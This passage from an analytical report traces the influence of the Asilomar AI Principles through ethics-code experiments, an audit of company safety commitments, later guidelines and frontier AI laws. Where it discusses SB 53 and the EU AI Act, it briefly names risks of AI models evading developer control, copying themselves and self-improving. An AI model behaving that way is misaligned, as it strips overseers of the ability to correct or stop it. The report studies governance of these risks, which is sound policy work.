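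The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. In one scenario, participants could copy their employer's data to a personal drive to work on it at home or stay late at the office. About 84% of the professionals chose to stay, whether or not they had seen the code. In another, which resembled Volkswagen's emissions fraud, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code were willing to write software that cheats a test, as were 21 of the 56 who had not.

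McNamara and colleagues concluded only that they had found no evidence that the code affects ethical decisions, but Khan, Badshah and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of AI*, cite the study as evidence that the code has no effect. With groups of 49 and 56, a difference on a single scenario has to reach roughly 20 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance, and the researchers set a stricter threshold because they were testing 11 scenarios. The study would probably have missed an effect on one decision in ten. The comparison group had heard about strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general appeal to ethics. It also measured what people said they would do rather than their actual behaviour.

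The experiment was a replication. Cleek and Leonard had run a similar one on business students in 1998 and also found no significant effect. McNamara and colleagues cite one other study with that result and six in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code. Enforcement may explain some of this disagreement. According to Mittelstadt, a 2010 meta-analysis by Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, but that codes did have an effect where organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them.

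News stories may influence people more than codes do. Nineteen of the students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them would write the cheating software, whereas 12 of the other 44 would. McNamara and colleagues suggested that developers might decide better if they saw how their choices resembled notorious cases. But knowledge of the scandal was not randomly assigned, and students who follow such news may already be more conscientious. This method would also be of limited use for the long-term principles, because superintelligence has not yet caused a catastrophe that developers could learn from.

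The experiment is discouraging for ordinary engineers. The participants read the ACM code minutes before they made their choices and believed that their imaginary employer cared about it, which was a much stronger reminder than having read the Asilomar list once in 2017. But signatories chose to endorse the list, so they may have cared more about its contents than the participants cared about the ACM's. The scenarios also dealt with everyday matters such as user data, code quality and honesty to customers, so they are little help in predicting how a laboratory director would decide whether to train a self-improving system, or in judging whether the principles influenced what funders and governments paid attention to.

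### An audit of company promises

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers, protecting their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), sharing information about risks and reporting what the models could and could not do. Because companies made these promises to a government, they were considerably stronger than a signature on FLI's list. As with the principles, nobody had set up a way to monitor compliance.

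Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched each company's own publications up to 31 December 2024 and awarded a point for each indicator where they found enough evidence that the company had met it. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

The average score was about 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off date. The results varied even more between indicators:

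| Indicator | Companies that met it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reports what its models can do | 16 |
| Belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Reports uses for which its models are unsuitable | 15 |
| Tests for all the kinds of risk listed in the commitments | 2 |
| Shares non-public information with government | 2 |
| Empowers its trust and safety team | 2 |
| Has a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
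| Supports initiatives that help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Companies did best where compliance also suited their business, since every developer wants customers to know what its models can do. They did much worse on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average for that commitment as both 17% and 22.9%. Only 17% fits their other results, because they report that 11 companies scored zero and none of the other five met all three indicators, which limits the average to at most 20.8%.

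A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. But the scoring was generous to companies whose conduct was mixed. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

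The wording of the commitments also made them hard to score. The two researchers agreed on 75.6% of their initial scores, which they call substantial agreement, but two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues say vague wording was a main cause of the disagreements. If trained researchers with a detailed rubric could not agree whether a company "empowers" a team, they would probably find it even harder to judge whether its safety measures were "strict" or its planning "commensurate" with a risk.

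The audit has no baseline, so it cannot show whether the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed first scored 69% on average, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices were already closer to the commitments. A company that was already testing its models in 2022 would have earned the same point whether or not it signed. To measure an effect, researchers would need to score companies before and after they signed, and compare them with similar companies that did not sign.

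The audit is most relevant to the Asilomar Principles because it tested voluntary commitments under better conditions. Identifiable companies had made public promises to a powerful government about products they were already selling, and they could document only about half of what the text described. The Asilomar Principles had none of those advantages, so it would be surprising if they had produced more compliance. The audit also shows how scores for the long-term principles can mislead. Watermarking, or marking AI-made content so that people can recognise it, received the highest average of any commitment, 92.2%, partly because companies that made no audio or images complied automatically. Every company would likewise have complied with Principle 23 in 2017, because nobody had built a superintelligence.

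Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what counts as fulfilling them, assign duties to the companies able to carry them out, and let the public verify the results. For example, companies could publish a report six months after signing. FLI could have asked signatories who ran laboratories for something similar, though some might then have refused to sign.

### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

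Mittelstadt's explanation for the weakness of AI principles is that they imitate medical ethics without the institutions that make medical ethics work. Doctors also rely on a few broad principles, such as respect for a patient's autonomy. He identifies four differences between the two fields:

| | Medicine | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Aims and duties | Doctors broadly share the aim of promoting the patient's health, and owe patients a duty to act in their interests | Companies owe their main duty to shareholders, and nobody has the protected position of a patient |
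| History and norms | Doctors have developed standards over centuries and revised them after scandals | Developers come from many disciplines and have no settled idea of what makes a good developer |
| Methods | Ethics committees, precedents and hospital policies turn principles into decisions | Researchers have mostly tried such methods in universities, not companies |
| Accountability | Patients can sue, and medical boards can take away a doctor's licence | Most developers need no licence, and a professional body can do little more than expel a member |

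Lin had doubted that AI researchers could adopt a professional code. In Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*, Lin describes the conference as an attempt to set standards "in a field that has no cohesive identity".

One objection to Mittelstadt's argument is that hospitals have budgets to balance and drug companies seek profits, yet medical ethics still works tolerably well. He answers that strict regulation stops those pressures from overriding patients' interests. This is a fair answer, but it makes his argument depend mostly on accountability. If regulation can restrain a drug company, it might also restrain an AI company that has no ancient professional tradition. Medicine's history, as he tells it, also suggests that tradition was not enough without regulation. Doctors had a long ethical tradition when some of them experimented on prisoners in Nazi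 Germany and others took part in the Tuskegee syphilis study in the United States. The Nuremberg Code followed the Nazi experiments in 1947, and the US National Research Act followed the Tuskegee study in 1974.

His first difference can matter for catastrophic risk as well as for privacy and fairness. No developer would profit from human extinction, but developers who share the aim of avoiding it can still compete in ways that defeat that aim. Two companies might both prefer that each spend six months testing a dangerous system. If either waits alone, it loses customers and removes only part of the danger, so both may launch at once. Each would need to verify that the other was waiting, and Principle 5, on avoiding corner-cutting, provides no way to do that.

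The lack of proven methods is a greater problem for the long-term principles than for most AI ethics. Doctors and hospital ethics committees can refine their rules by reviewing past mistakes, but developers cannot learn how to prevent extinction by trial and error. They would have to rely on theory, near misses and experiments with weaker systems, none of which would show for certain that a safeguard would work on a superintelligence.

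Mittelstadt proposes licences for developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with facial recognition for the police. A professional body could then end a career by withdrawing a licence. He acknowledges that large teams build these systems and that it is usually impossible to trace a fault to one person, so he also calls for an ethics of organisations. This is directly relevant to the Asilomar Principles because individuals signed them, but companies decide what to train and when to release it.

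### Two critiques of the principles themselves

Garbowski (2017), in *A Critical Analysis of the Asilomar AI Principles*, considers the list a good starting point but "not enough" to make AI safe without more precise concepts and strict regulation. He calls for, in order, clear definitions, a consistent set of values, laws with effective enforcement, and independent institutions to oversee how the laws work in practice. He also writes that industry representatives and researchers "have accepted to follow" the guidelines. This overstates what they did, because they had only expressed support for the text and it was not yet clear whether they would follow it.

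His proposals for law and independent oversight would fill the most obvious gaps. But his first step could hold up the rest, because he wants to define terms such as "human being", "intelligence" and "common good", and philosophers may never agree on them. Regulators often manage without such agreement. As Mittelstadt notes, people disagree about what "health" means, but medicine has enforceable standards. A rule on self-improving AI could work without a complete theory of intelligence, but it would need a workable test for which systems it covers.

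Gábor (2022), in *Critique of the Asilomar AI Principles*, raises a more basic doubt about whether AI can be kept within limits that suit humans. He argues that evolution tends towards greater complexity and technology towards greater autonomy, so any limits can at best gain time. In his view, humans will also have to adapt. If he is right, the principles would eventually fail even if they were perfectly enforced.

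The evolutionary part of this argument is weak. Natural selection does not always favour complexity, and many parasites have become simpler than their ancestors. AI systems become more autonomous because companies choose to build them that way, and companies respond to laws and prices. Limits that only gained time could still be valuable if researchers used that time to solve the problem of control.

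### The 1975 precedent

The recommendations of the 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA became conditions of US public funding, so a biologist who ignored them risked losing the money for her laboratory. FLI's conference had no similar means of enforcement, because no public funder made the Asilomar Principles a condition of funding at the time and FLI had no power to make one do so.

The recommendations were also specific enough to check. In 1974, Paul Berg and ten other leading researchers had called for a voluntary pause on high-risk experiments until the field could meet. According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, the meeting then shaped both biosafety levels, which match precautions to the danger of an experiment, and the development of organisms that could not survive outside a laboratory. An inspector can see whether a laboratory has the equipment for its level. Principle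 22 sets no levels and names no equipment, although some AI companies later wrote their own graded safety policies.

The biologists had a further reason to accept rules, because agreeing on precautions allowed them to end their pause in research. Alexander Capron, who attended the meeting, recalls in WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* that concern about dangers had prompted it, but that participants were "mostly worked up about how exciting it will be to do the work". AI researchers in 2017 had not paused anything, so strict rules would have limited their freedom without any immediate benefit to them.

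Copying the funding rule would not have worked for AI, because a condition on public grants does not bind a company that pays for its own experiments. By 2017, companies such as Google and Facebook were paying for much of the most advanced work. The conference's sponsors also gave grants and could have made compliance a condition of them, but those grants mostly went to safety researchers, who were the least likely to need the rule. A government would have needed another way to enforce the rule on companies, such as a licence to operate or a condition on public contracts.

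Some historians and critics doubt that the 1975 meeting deserves imitation. *Taking responsibility*, an assessment for the meeting's 50th anniversary in 2025, argues that the meeting's real legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves, rather than any specific rule. According to the paper, self-regulation may win public acquiescence and protect scientists' autonomy for a while, but it eventually breeds distrust. This claim is hard to test because distrust of biotechnology has other causes, including commercial interests. If it is correct, making research funding conditional on the Asilomar Principles would have made them more effective but not more legitimate, since the same invited experts would still have written them.

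The anniversary summit did not recreate the 1975 arrangement either. Its 27 entreaties, which Rice University archived as a reference for scholars, policy-makers and the public, are not binding.

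## What later AI ethics guidelines kept and dropped

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) describes the Asilomar Principles as "one of the earliest and most influential sets of AI governance principles". Elsewhere, FLI writes that people broadly recognise them as "formative" for later work on AI ethics, but it doesn't name anyone who does. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab reprints FLI's first description, so it adds no independent support.

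The Asilomar Principles were not the first ethical guidelines for AI, but they came before most others, so most drafters could have read them. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) collected 84 sets of guidelines and found that 88% of them appeared after 2016. About ten were therefore older than the Asilomar Principles, including a British research council's principles of robotics (2011) and the tenets of the Partnership on AI (2016), an association of companies such as Google, Facebook and IBM. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues' *Worldwide AI ethics* (2023) reviewed 200 documents and dated 61 of them to 2018, the peak year.

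Influence is harder to establish, and could mean an effect on conduct or on other texts. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, asks whether guidelines affect people's decisions about AI and answers "No, most often not". Mittelstadt's view is similar. An effect on other texts should at least leave traces researchers can look for.

### How researchers compared the guidelines

At least four other studies compared AI guidelines. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) searched for keywords on ten topics, including AGI and superintelligence. *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) tried to merge the best-known lists into one. *Principles for AI* (Clarke, 2019) scored documents against a master list of 50 principles. Fjeld and colleagues (2020) grouped the contents of 36 documents into eight themes, which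 Corrêa and colleagues summarise.

| Study | Sample | Method | Result for long-term subjects or for Asilomar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 27 proposals | Keyword search, with software adding words of similar meaning | Most proposals do not cover AGI or superintelligence |
| Floridi and Cowls | 6 documents | Sorted 47 principles under five headings | Recursive self-improvement falls under avoiding harm |
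| Jobin and colleagues | 84 documents | Labelled passages by hand and grouped them into 11 principles | No category for superintelligence or existential risk |
| Hagendorff | 21 documents | Marked which of 22 issues each document discusses | Claims that none discusses existential threats |
| Clarke | 22 documents | Scored each against 50 principles | Asilomar reflects 11 of the 50 |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 documents | Grouped principles into eight themes | No theme for superintelligence or existential risk |
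| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 documents | Coded by hand for 17 principles and for short-term or long-term concerns | 2% deal mainly with long-term problems |

The choice of samples supports part of FLI's claim. Floridi and Cowls picked only six documents, which they considered highly reputable, and put Asilomar first. Hagendorff chose guidelines that had proved relevant in the international debate. He found that the Asilomar list covers 12 of his 22 issues in only 646 words, while guidelines from scientific bodies cover 10.5 on average and those from industry 9.1. He left out a 2017 book on AI guidelines by Paula Boddington because he thought it merely repeated the Asilomar Principles. FLI had funded that book, so the book is weak evidence of influence outside the institute's circle.

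Research on AI ethics guidelines also uses Asilomar's vocabulary. Jobin and colleagues used "non-subversion", the title of Principle 17, as a label, and Hagendorff used "science-policy link", the title of Principle 3. The people who study guidelines evidently read the Asilomar list closely, but that does not show that the people who write guidelines did.

Clarke gave the Asilomar Principles 11 out of 50, the same score as the Internet Society's document and higher than the Association for Computing Machinery's, which scored 5. He built his master list by combining these documents with eight others on the ethics of information technology, so the score measures how complete a document is, and a short list could score badly even if it was widely copied.

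### The subjects that became standard

Later guidelines mostly cover problems with AI already in use. Of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues examined, 73 mention transparency, 68 justice or fairness, 60 the avoidance of harm, 60 responsibility and 47 privacy. Hagendorff found privacy, accountability and fairness each in 17 of the 21 documents he examined. Fjeld and colleagues found fairness in all 36 documents they examined.

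The Asilomar Principles cover most of these subjects, but none of the 23 mentions bias or discrimination. Hagendorff still credits the list with covering fairness, presumably because Principles 14 and 15 call for sharing the benefits of AI. Sharing wealth is different from ensuring that a program does not reject loan applicants because of their race. The demand for non-discrimination, one of the most common in later guidelines, therefore probably came from elsewhere. Corrêa and colleagues point to a 2016 investigation of COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending. It found that among people who did not go on to reoffend, black people were almost twice as likely as white people to be labelled high-risk.

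Many guidelines also come from organisations with little reason to discuss superintelligence. Jobin and colleagues' sample includes a Finnish financial group, a telephone company and the Royal College of Physicians. A hospital that uses software to read scans needs a rule about patient data much more urgently than one about self-improving machines. Hagendorff adds that the most popular principles tend to be those for which engineers already have technical tools, such as methods for detecting bias.

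His other explanation is less convincing. He suggests that computer scientists wrote most of the guidelines and that "real" experts generally find the idea of strong AI absurd. But AI researchers made up most of the committee that organised the Asilomar conference, and they still included superintelligence in the principles.

### Superintelligence in later guidelines

Hagendorff writes that no guideline in his sample discusses malevolent AGI or existential threats, and he calls this omission the "most striking". He is wrong about the Asilomar Principles, which are in the sample. Principle 21 mentions existential risks and Principle 23 mentions superintelligence. Both mentions are brief, but his method counts brief mentions when a guideline is so short that it contains only brief mentions, as the Asilomar list does.

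The keyword search by Zeng and colleagues has a different weakness. Their starting terms for this topic were "AGI", "superintelligence" and "super intelligence". They added related words using word vectors, which represent words as numbers so that software can compare their meanings. A proposal counted as covering a topic if it contained at least one matching word. Of the five long-term principles, only Principle 23 contains a starting term, so a later list that copied the other four might not have been counted unless it contained one of the added words.

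Keywords can also produce false matches. Zeng and colleagues note that "self-improvement" refers to a danger in machines in the Asilomar Principles, whereas the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence uses it for something its members should strive for.

Jobin and colleagues read the documents instead of relying on keywords, but they sorted the contents by ethical value. A sentence about preventing human extinction would presumably go under avoiding harm, along with sentences about data security. For example, they cite the Asilomar list on mitigating risks without specifying which risks. Some documents may therefore mention existential risk even though the study has no category for it.

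The closest evidence comes from Corrêa and colleagues, who judged that 47% of the 200 documents they reviewed dealt mainly with short-term problems, 52% with both short-term and long-term ones, and 2% mainly with long-term ones such as misaligned AGI. Academic institutions wrote about two-thirds of the documents in the last group and non-profits wrote a third, which suggests that the group contained only three documents.

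The 52% may include documents that don't mention superintelligence, because the category also covers autonomous weapons, job losses, environmental damage and the need to update schools. None of the seven studies reports how many guidelines written after January 2017 mention superintelligence, self-improving AI or human extinction. Zeng and colleagues' finding that most do not is plausible, but it is based on 27 proposals from 2018 or earlier.

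### From Asilomar to the EU guidelines

The later guidelines most clearly descended from the Asilomar Principles came from AI4People, a European project that set out to advise policy-makers on a "Good AI Society". In *AI4People*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) listed the Asilomar Principles first among six sources. The others were the Montreal Declaration, a report from the engineers' body IEEE, a statement by a European Commission ethics group, a House of Lords report and the Partnership on AI's tenets.

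The six documents the AI4People team reviewed contained 47 principles. Asilomar supplied 18 of them, more than any other document, even though the team left out its five principles on research. The team sorted the 47 under the four principles of medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. It then added a fifth, "explicability", which covers both understanding how a system works and knowing who is responsible for it. Floridi and Cowls presented the same analysis in their 2019 paper.

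In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. *Trustworthiness of voting advice applications in Europe* lists the guidelines' four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and seven requirements. The long-term principles lost most of their content on the way:

| Asilomar principle | AI4People's five principles | EU principles and requirements |
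|---|---|---|
| 19, Capability Caution | Its title appears in a heading, and the text mentions caution about "upper limits" | Nothing comparable |
| 20, Importance | No mention | Nothing comparable |
| 21, Risks | No mention of catastrophic or existential risk | Prevention of harm in general |
| 22, Recursive Self-Improvement | A threat to avoid, alongside an arms race | Technical robustness and safety in general |
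| 23, Common Good | An example of doing good, without the word "superintelligence" | Societal and environmental well-being in general |

The change to Principle 23 matters most. At Asilomar, it set a condition on building superintelligence. AI4People grouped it with a House of Lords proposal that people should develop AI "for the common good and the benefit of humanity". Without the reference to superintelligence, the principle becomes a general aim for AI, which a company could meet by making a good translation program.

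AI4People's recommendations also dealt with nearer-term problems. The first 17 of its 20 action points cover topics such as compensation for harm, audits, explanations in court and a European oversight agency, and none of those 17 mentions superintelligence or self-improving systems. The EU guidelines could refer to longer-term concerns outside their main principles and requirements, but a developer following those principles and requirements would not have to consider such concerns.

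Floridi and Cowls write that the EU group "largely adopted" their framework and that its guidelines in turn influenced the OECD's recommendation on AI, which reached 42 countries. Floridi discloses that he chaired AI4People and sat on the EU group, so he was well placed to know but also had an interest in the claim being true. The EU group's use of the word "explicability" supports the claim, because it is not one of the traditional principles of medical ethics and an expert group starting from scratch would more probably have chosen "transparency". However, the EU's four principles do not include beneficence. Floridi and Cowls still credit the guidelines with it, presumably because of the requirement on well-being.

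This evidence shows AI4People's influence on the EU more clearly than it shows Asilomar's. Floridi and Cowls mark which of the five principles each source contains, and they find all five in the Montreal Declaration, the European ethics group's statement and the House of Lords report. AI4People did draw on Asilomar, but would probably have arrived at the same five headings without it.

### The Beijing AI Principles

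One prominent list, the Beijing AI Principles, did address superintelligence. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published it in May 2019 and, according to Hagendorff, China's Ministry of Science and Technology backed it. The final principle, on long-term planning, encourages continuing research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence. Hagendorff included this list in his sample too, so it is a second exception to his claim about omissions.

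The passage is closest to Principles 20 and 21, which call for planning in proportion to the stakes. It has no equivalent of the strict controls in Principle 22 or the condition in Principle 23 about whom superintelligence should serve. A call for research is also easier for a developer to accept than a limit on what it may build.

The Beijing list does not credit Asilomar. A more immediate source may be Yi Zeng, who directed the Beijing academy's research centre on AI ethics and safety. In a 2018 paper, he and his colleagues complained that most proposals ignored AGI and superintelligence, and recommended "long-term strategic design" for both. Zeng knew of the Asilomar principles, since the paper placed them first in its list of 27 proposals.

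The Asilomar Principles could therefore have influenced the Beijing AI Principles through Zeng. But he could also have supported the passage because he had noticed the gap in other lists, or because the subject interested him. His paper calls for guidelines that treat humans and future AI as "cognitive living systems" in harmony with each other, an idea that does not appear in the Asilomar Principles.

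### Why similar wording does not prove influence

Later guidelines may share ideas with the Asilomar Principles because both drew on the same earlier work. Medical ethics had principles about avoiding harm and respecting autonomy long before anyone wrote guidelines for AI, and FLI's organisers compiled their first draft from existing reports.

It can also be unclear which document borrowed from which. Principle 14 states that AI technologies should "benefit and empower as many people as possible". The Partnership on AI's tenets contain the same words, and Jobin and colleagues date those tenets to 2016. If this tenet had its present wording then, Asilomar's drafters may have copied it. UNI Global Union, a trade union federation, also used "as many people as possible" in its December 2017 principles and could have taken the phrase from either document.

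Shared authors are another complication. Francesca Rossi served on Asilomar's organising committee, signed the principles and then co-wrote the AI4People report. She may have drawn on the Asilomar text for the report, or simply held the same views both times. Effy Vayena co-wrote both that report and the study by Jobin and colleagues, so the people comparing guidelines sometimes also wrote them.

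Common words are especially weak evidence that a later guideline borrowed from Asilomar. In an invented example, 20 of 100 later guidelines borrowed from it. If all 20 mention transparency, and so do 70 of the other 80, a guideline that mentions transparency has a 22% chance of being a borrower, barely above the 20% chance for one picked at random. If five borrowers and only one other guideline include a rule about self-replicating AI, a guideline with that rule has an 83% chance of being a borrower. Rare ideas are much stronger evidence, and the long-term principles contain more of them than any other part of the Asilomar list.

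### What would prove it

The AI4People report explicitly cites the Asilomar Principles, which is the simplest proof that its drafters used them. The citation does not prove that the principles changed the report, because an author can add a famous document to a list of sources after making all the decisions.

Drafting records from the EU group and the Beijing academy would do more to settle FLI's claim than another count of how often guidelines mention privacy. For example, the minutes of an expert group might show that its first draft did not mention self-improving AI, that a member then proposed Principle 22, and that the next draft contained a version of it. Interviews with the drafters could fill some gaps, although people may misremember where an idea came from.

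Distinctive phrases can help trace Asilomar's influence where no such records exist. Corrêa and colleagues released their data openly, which gives researchers a starting point for searching 200 documents. "Widely shared ethical ideals" could come straight from Bostrom's book, so "rather than one state or organization", which the Asilomar version added, would be a better sign of Asilomar's influence.

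## Use by legislatures and in later open letters

California's Legislature cited the Asilomar Principles by name in 2018, which is more direct evidence of their influence than similar wording would be. The principles later appeared in a few other legislative documents and in one widely read open letter.

### California's endorsement

The California Legislature's *ACR-215 23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) reprints the whole list. In it, the Legislature supports the principles as "guiding values for the development of artificial intelligence and of related public policy". The resolution's only instruction is for the Assembly's chief clerk to send copies to its author, Assembly member Kevin Kiley.

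Open States' *ACR 215* (2018) lists 73 sponsors and gives these dates and votes:

| Date in 2018 | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 5 April | Kiley introduces the resolution | None |
| 19 June | Assembly privacy committee approves it | 10 to 0 |
| 25 June | Assembly adopts it | No count given |
| 14 August | Senate judiciary committee approves it | 5 to 0 |
| 30 August | Senate adopts it | 39 to 0 |
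| 7 September | Secretary of State files it | None |

A concurrent resolution states a shared opinion of both houses or settles their internal business, and it does not go to the governor. Under California's constitution, the Legislature can make law only by statute, so ACR 215 created no duty, budget or penalty. It gave nobody the power to stop a company from building a self-improving system without safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) calls the vote historic, but acknowledges that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations".

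Because legislators risked nothing by supporting the resolution, the 39 to 0 vote is weak evidence that any of them would have supported a binding version of Principle 22. They also spent little time on it. The recordings linked to the California Legislature's *ACR 215* (2018) total 62 minutes across two committees and two floor sessions, and some of that time may have gone to other business. Kiley argued for the measure publicly, partly on economic grounds, since he expected it to reinforce California's "competitive edge" in AI.

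The resolution also overstates the signatories' standing. It says more than 1,200 of "the world's leading AI researchers" endorsed the principles, but anyone could sign FLI's form.

### What happened to the second resolution

In June 2023 another Assembly member, Josh Hoover, introduced a nearly identical measure, *ACR 96* (California Legislature, 2023). It updates the count of signatories to 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 "leaders in government, industry, and academia". These add up to 5,720, the same as FLI's latest total, so the list has apparently not grown since then. The second figure seems to include everyone who was not an AI researcher, not only leaders.

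The Assembly adopted ACR 96 on 14 August by 74 votes to 0, with six members absent, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2023). The measure was on the consent calendar, a list of uncontroversial measures that members pass without debate. The Senate referred it to its judiciary committee on 23 August.

Databases list conflicting statuses for ACR 96. *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, lists it as enacted on 30 November 2024. In September 2024, LegiScan still listed it as in the Senate committee. CalMatters, a news organisation that tracks California bills, marks it "Failed".

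CalMatters is right that ACR 96 was not adopted. Open States' *ACR 96* (2023) shows no Senate vote and only the text as introduced, whereas an adopted resolution, such as ACR 215, also has a final, filed version. Unfinished measures lapsed when the two-year session ended on 30 November 2024. The enactment date in AGORA is probably that end date, entered by mistake.

The bill's history gives no reason for the failure, and no organisation had registered support or opposition when the Assembly committee considered the bill. One possible reason is that California had just adopted a different list. The California Legislature's *SCR 17* supports the White House's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", which covers safe and effective systems, discrimination, data privacy, explanation and human alternatives. According to LegiScan's *CA SCR17* (2023), the Assembly adopted SCR 17 on the same day as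 ACR 96, and the Secretary of State filed it on the day the Senate sent ACR 96 to committee. In SCR 17, the Legislature commits itself to "examining and implementing" the principles in its own laws and policies, which is more than it promised for the Asilomar list. But the Senate may have seen no need to repeat a resolution it had already passed in 2018.

Legislative staff paid little attention to the long-term principles. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *ACR 96 (Hoover)* (2023) suggests using the Asilomar principles in decisions about facial recognition, licence plate readers, social media feeds and automated decisions. It adds that the measure "does not speak specifically to the existential threat" raised in a recent open letter about extinction. Yet the analysis reprints Principle 21, which mentions existential risks.

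### Vermont and the House of Lords

FLI brought the principles to the Vermont General Assembly through Anthony Aguirre, one of its founders. The House Committee on Energy and Technology lists them among the documents he supplied on 28 April 2021. He also gave written testimony and comments on two AI bills, H.410 and H.263. The committee's page carries a notice that posting a document does not mean endorsing it.

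The Vermont House later merged the bills and passed the merged bill unanimously (VPIRG's *AI Bill moves to VT Senate*). It provided for a state commission on AI, and its lead sponsor, Brian Cina, said it addressed many recommendations of a state task force that worked from 2018 to 2020. That task force is a more likely source for the bill than a document FLI submitted in 2021. FLI used the principles in lobbying, but the Vermont record does not show that legislators adopted them.

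The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *AI in the UK* (2018) proposed five principles. The first, according to Digital Watch's *UK parliamentary committee issues recommendations on AI*, appeals to the common good, and AI4People later grouped it with Principle 23. The phrase "common good" is too ordinary to establish that the committee drew on Principle 23, though it could have, since it took evidence between June 2017 and March 2018. The Lords' principle also applies to all AI and sets no condition on superintelligence.

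### Binding rules on the same dangers

By September 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted safety laws for frontier AI (the most capable models), and the European Union also had binding rules. These laws cover some of the dangers in Principles 21 and 22, but they did not come from the Principles.

California's 2025 law SB 53 requires large developers to publish a frontier safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incidents it covers include a model evading its developer's control. Developers must also consider dangers from models that they use only internally. This matters for Principle 22 because a company would probably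 run a self-improving system in its own laboratory long before selling it.

The findings in SB 53 credit a state working group on frontier models and do not mention Asilomar. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, was a state senator when the Senate approved ACR 215, so he had a chance to read the principles. Statutes seldom cite ethical codes, so the missing citation is weak evidence against influence. Still, SB 53 specifies which companies are responsible, sets thresholds and provides for fines, none of which could have come from the Asilomar text.

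New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois' SB 315 are the other two state laws. In September 2026, the sponsors of all three laws issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), which called on AI companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. The sponsors thought that AI was advancing faster than governments could act, but they did not present the framework as a substitute for regulation. Principle 5 already calls for developers to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, but it lacks the independent checks that the sponsors proposed. The statement does not cite Principle 5.

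The EU's AI Act comes closer to the wording of Principle 22. Its preamble lists several risks of the most powerful general-purpose models, including that they might copy themselves or train other models. It attributes this concern to "international approaches" in general. The EU's 2025 code of practice, which developers can follow to show compliance, lists loss of control as one of four risks they must always assess. It also includes self-improvement and the automation of AI research among the capabilities to consider. Neither text names the Asilomar Principles.

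The AI Act cites the 2019 guidelines from the European Commission's expert group, so Asilomar may have had an indirect effect through AI4People. But the long-term principles had lost most of their content by the time those guidelines appeared. The passages on self-replication and loss of control therefore probably came from elsewhere, such as the international discussions of AI safety that began in 2023. Neither the Act nor SB 53 contains anything like Principle 23, so a developer that complied with both could build superintelligence for the sole benefit of its shareholders.

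### The 2023 pause letter

The most prominent use of a long-term principle is in the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter quotes Principle 20, on planning for advanced AI with care and resources to match, and claims that "this level of planning and management is not happening".

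The letter accuses AI companies of failing to take the "commensurate" care that Principle 20 calls for. Its main evidence is that they were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their makers could not understand or reliably control. But Principle 20 does not specify how much care is commensurate, so a company could reply that its safety team was large enough. FLI therefore had to add a capability threshold, a minimum period and a requirement that the pause be public and verifiable, so that outsiders could check whether companies had complied. The letter also calls for protocols that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and supports this standard by citing the OECD's AI principles rather than Principle 6, on safety, from FLI's own list.

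By 5 May 2023, the Future of Life Institute had counted 27,565 of the eventual 31,810 signatures. None of the leading AI companies announced the pause.

The letter also brought Principle 20 back to the California Legislature. In May 2023 a member of the Assembly introduced *AJR 6* (2023), which copied most of the letter, including its quotation of the principle, and cited it in urging the federal government to impose a six-month moratorium. The resolution went to the Assembly's privacy committee on 11 May, but the committee took no action on it. Its members may have doubted that a state should advise Washington on the matter, or thought a moratorium was a bad idea. Two months later, the same committee voted 10 to 0 for ACR 96, which expressed general support for all 23 principles.

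### A prohibition with conditions

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) launched a much shorter text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions are met. The statement does not mention the Asilomar Principles, although FLI still describes itself on its home page as "best known for" them.

| | Principle 23 | 2025 statement |
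|---|---|---|
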